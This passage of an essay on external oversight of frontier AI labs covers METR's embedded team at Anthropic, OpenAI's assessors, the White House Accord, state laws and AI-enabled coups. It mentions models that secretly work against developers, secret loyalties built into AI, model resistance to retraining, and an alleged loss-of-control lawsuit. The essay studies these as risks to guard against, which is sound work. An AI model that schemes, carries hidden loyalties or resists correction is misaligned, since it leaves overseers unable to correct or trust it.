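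Anthropic next chose a more independent evaluator. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, office space and access to roughly the same tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. METR can publish its findings without approval, though Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how it designs its models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may tell the public what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the removal. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, but those inspectors work for agencies that can restrict the banks, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can only publish.

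METR had already publicly criticised its host. In May, METR (2026) said that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. For its larger assessment, published on 5 November, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks. This assessment began before the embedded scheme and was separate from it. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated this acceleration.

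Outsiders could not have learned this from Anthropic's publications, but they can't check it. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is serious, since publishing details that speed up AI development would undermine the purpose of the assessment. But the public must trust METR's judgement about evidence that Anthropic chose to withhold.

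The assessment also raised the question of whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own policy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it appears to have done so already, as Zvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR has no power to settle the question, because Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold and what to do about it.

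OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and their access is narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they can talk to.

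The agreements have some value because Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Zvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the access falls far short of what Altman promised, and that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still keep the promise.

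Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of the three told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) or wrote publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, an employee who saw colleagues lose their jobs could reasonably decide to say less.

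Even evaluators with full access have too little time and too few reliable methods. The researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that short visits and limited access are common and make evaluations less rigorous. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether a test result is good evidence of how a model behaves outside the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

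### The White House Accord and binding laws

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, so a company that stopped cooperating would suffer embarrassment but no legal penalty. The accord may still have had some effect, because OpenAI cited it when announcing the four assessors.

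State laws are binding but mostly require disclosure. Anthropic supported SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, which The Decoder describes as transparency bills. California's law makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic takes in that much in less than seven minutes at its October rate of sales. A compulsory audit would provide a check that disclosure can't, because the company could not refuse the auditor. But someone would still need the authority to act on any danger the auditor found.

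| Check | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Nothing, but it can warn the public |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, records and staff | Nothing, but most can publish some findings |
| White House Accord | What each company agrees to show an auditor | Nothing |
| State transparency laws | Safety plans and reported incidents | Little before a launch; states can fine violations |
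| The agency Amodei proposes | Results of compulsory tests | The release of a dangerous model |

The last row covers Amodei's proposal that qualified third parties test models for dangers involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. The European Union has a similar power over the sale of general-purpose models in its market. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the code of practice accompanying its law asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Blocking sales would also do little about a company that used a dangerous system only internally.

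Courts can act without a company's consent. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, claiming that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Nobody has proved those claims in court yet, but if the case continues, OpenAI might have to produce documents it would not have chosen to show an evaluator.

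### AI systems that refuse to help seize power

The more people a leader needs in order to seize power, the harder it is to keep the plot secret. If a plot needs 500 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Five hundred copies of one AI model offer no such protection, because they would probably all refuse or all obey.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives three reasons to worry that company executives and heads of state, as well as military officers, could use AI to seize power. Leaders could use AI systems loyal to them to replace people who might refuse to take part. Someone could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that the government or the army then used. And a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy,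 weapons development or hacking.

Some researchers propose that developers train their systems to refuse to help anyone, including the developers' own leaders, seize power illegitimately. They also propose that independent auditors check the systems for secret loyalties, and that security be strong enough that no individual can alter the systems unnoticed. Developers should share their most powerful capabilities with several bodies that can check one another. Governments should put such rules into law and contracts, require military AI to obey the law, and avoid depending on a single supplier.

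Anthropic and OpenAI have both written some of these safeguards into the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to refuse to help any group take illegitimate and extreme control of society, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using its models to erode people's participation in civic life. These limits could be very useful against a single rogue executive, who would have to get around the model's refusals or ask engineers for a model without them.

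A model's refusals are a weaker safeguard when the leaders act together, because they can have the next model trained to obey. Making a model resist retraining would be dangerous, since nobody could correct its mistakes. Anthropic's constitution therefore lets Claude refuse a task but tells it not to sabotage human oversight. A model that can only refuse needs people to provide other checks. For example, a company could require approval from outside the leadership before anyone changed what the model is trained to refuse, keep records that nobody inside could delete, and give auditors every version of the model it uses, including versions it never sells.

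A model would also have to recognise an illegitimate request. A general planning to overthrow an elected government may ask for similar help to one planning to defend it. Claude's constitution tells it to consider whether people are gaining power through a fair process, whether courts or elections can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Those criteria are sensible, but someone plotting a coup could lie about all three or divide the work into tasks that each look harmless.

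### Broad and legitimate authority

Most of these safeguards still need someone to decide whether a risk is acceptable. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that people who make such decisions should seek "as broad and legitimate authority" as the circumstances allow. He expects the first AI catastrophe to come from a company that miscalculated a danger or didn't believe in it. If so, the threat of lawsuits won't be enough, because a company that sees no danger won't expect to be sued.

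Saunders criticised Anthropic on these grounds in 2024, when California was considering a safety bill called SB 1047. The bill would have created a Frontier Model Division to advise the state's attorney general, with no power to impose fines. Anthropic persuaded legislators to remove the division, arguing that its mandate was vague and that its politics might harm start-ups. Saunders thought a responsible company would have tried to improve it instead. The governor later vetoed the bill. Amodei now wants an agency with much more power than the one his company opposed, citing the dangers that Mythos revealed. Those dangers are a good reason to change his mind, but California might have had two more years of experience if he had supported a modest version in 2024.

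Critics of the principle replied that judgements may become simpler and more confused as the audience widens. They thought a small group of trusted experts could examine a decision more closely. Saunders accepted that he had perhaps been too idealistic. The discussion produced a more practical version, which was to ask how many well-informed people without a conflict of interest have studied the decision, how much they differ from one another, and whether they broadly agree. Suppose a company published its case for launching a system, and experts in many countries found it sound apart from a few dissenters. The launch would have far more authority than one approved by employees and ten advisers chosen by the company, even if both groups reached the same answer.

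Expert agreement would still not amount to the democratic consent that Häggström asks for.

### When governments are part of the danger

Governments may be too slow to use such authority well. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a wise tree-like creature who takes a day to greet another tree. Governments may also be unwilling to use their authority. Trump, for example, praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". A ruler who wanted to take over an AI project could also use a safety agency to do it.

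One safeguard is to let the agency stop a launch but not direct the project. It then couldn't order a company to train a model that serves the president. It could still misuse its veto, for instance by delaying a company that had criticised the government and approving its rival. The law could limit this by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and decide by a deadline, and by allowing a quick appeal to a court.

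Another safeguard is to require approval from more than one body, such as the company and a regulatory agency. Extra vetoes help only if the bodies judge independently, and the company may be able to influence the agency. They also block more safe systems. If the company and the agency each wrongly reject a safe system 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will reject 19% of safe systems. People who fear that superintelligence will cause extinction will accept that error rate more readily than people who think it could soon cure most diseases.

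A national veto leaves foreign rivals free to continue, which is the usual argument for an international body. But such a body may lack the power to act on what it finds. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors could report what they saw in North Korea, but only governments could respond. After North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, those governments disagreed about what to do, although they had nearly four years' warning before it tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. States that wanted to inspect AI projects would have to agree beforehand how to respond to a breach, because a project that expelled its inspectors might leave them much less time.
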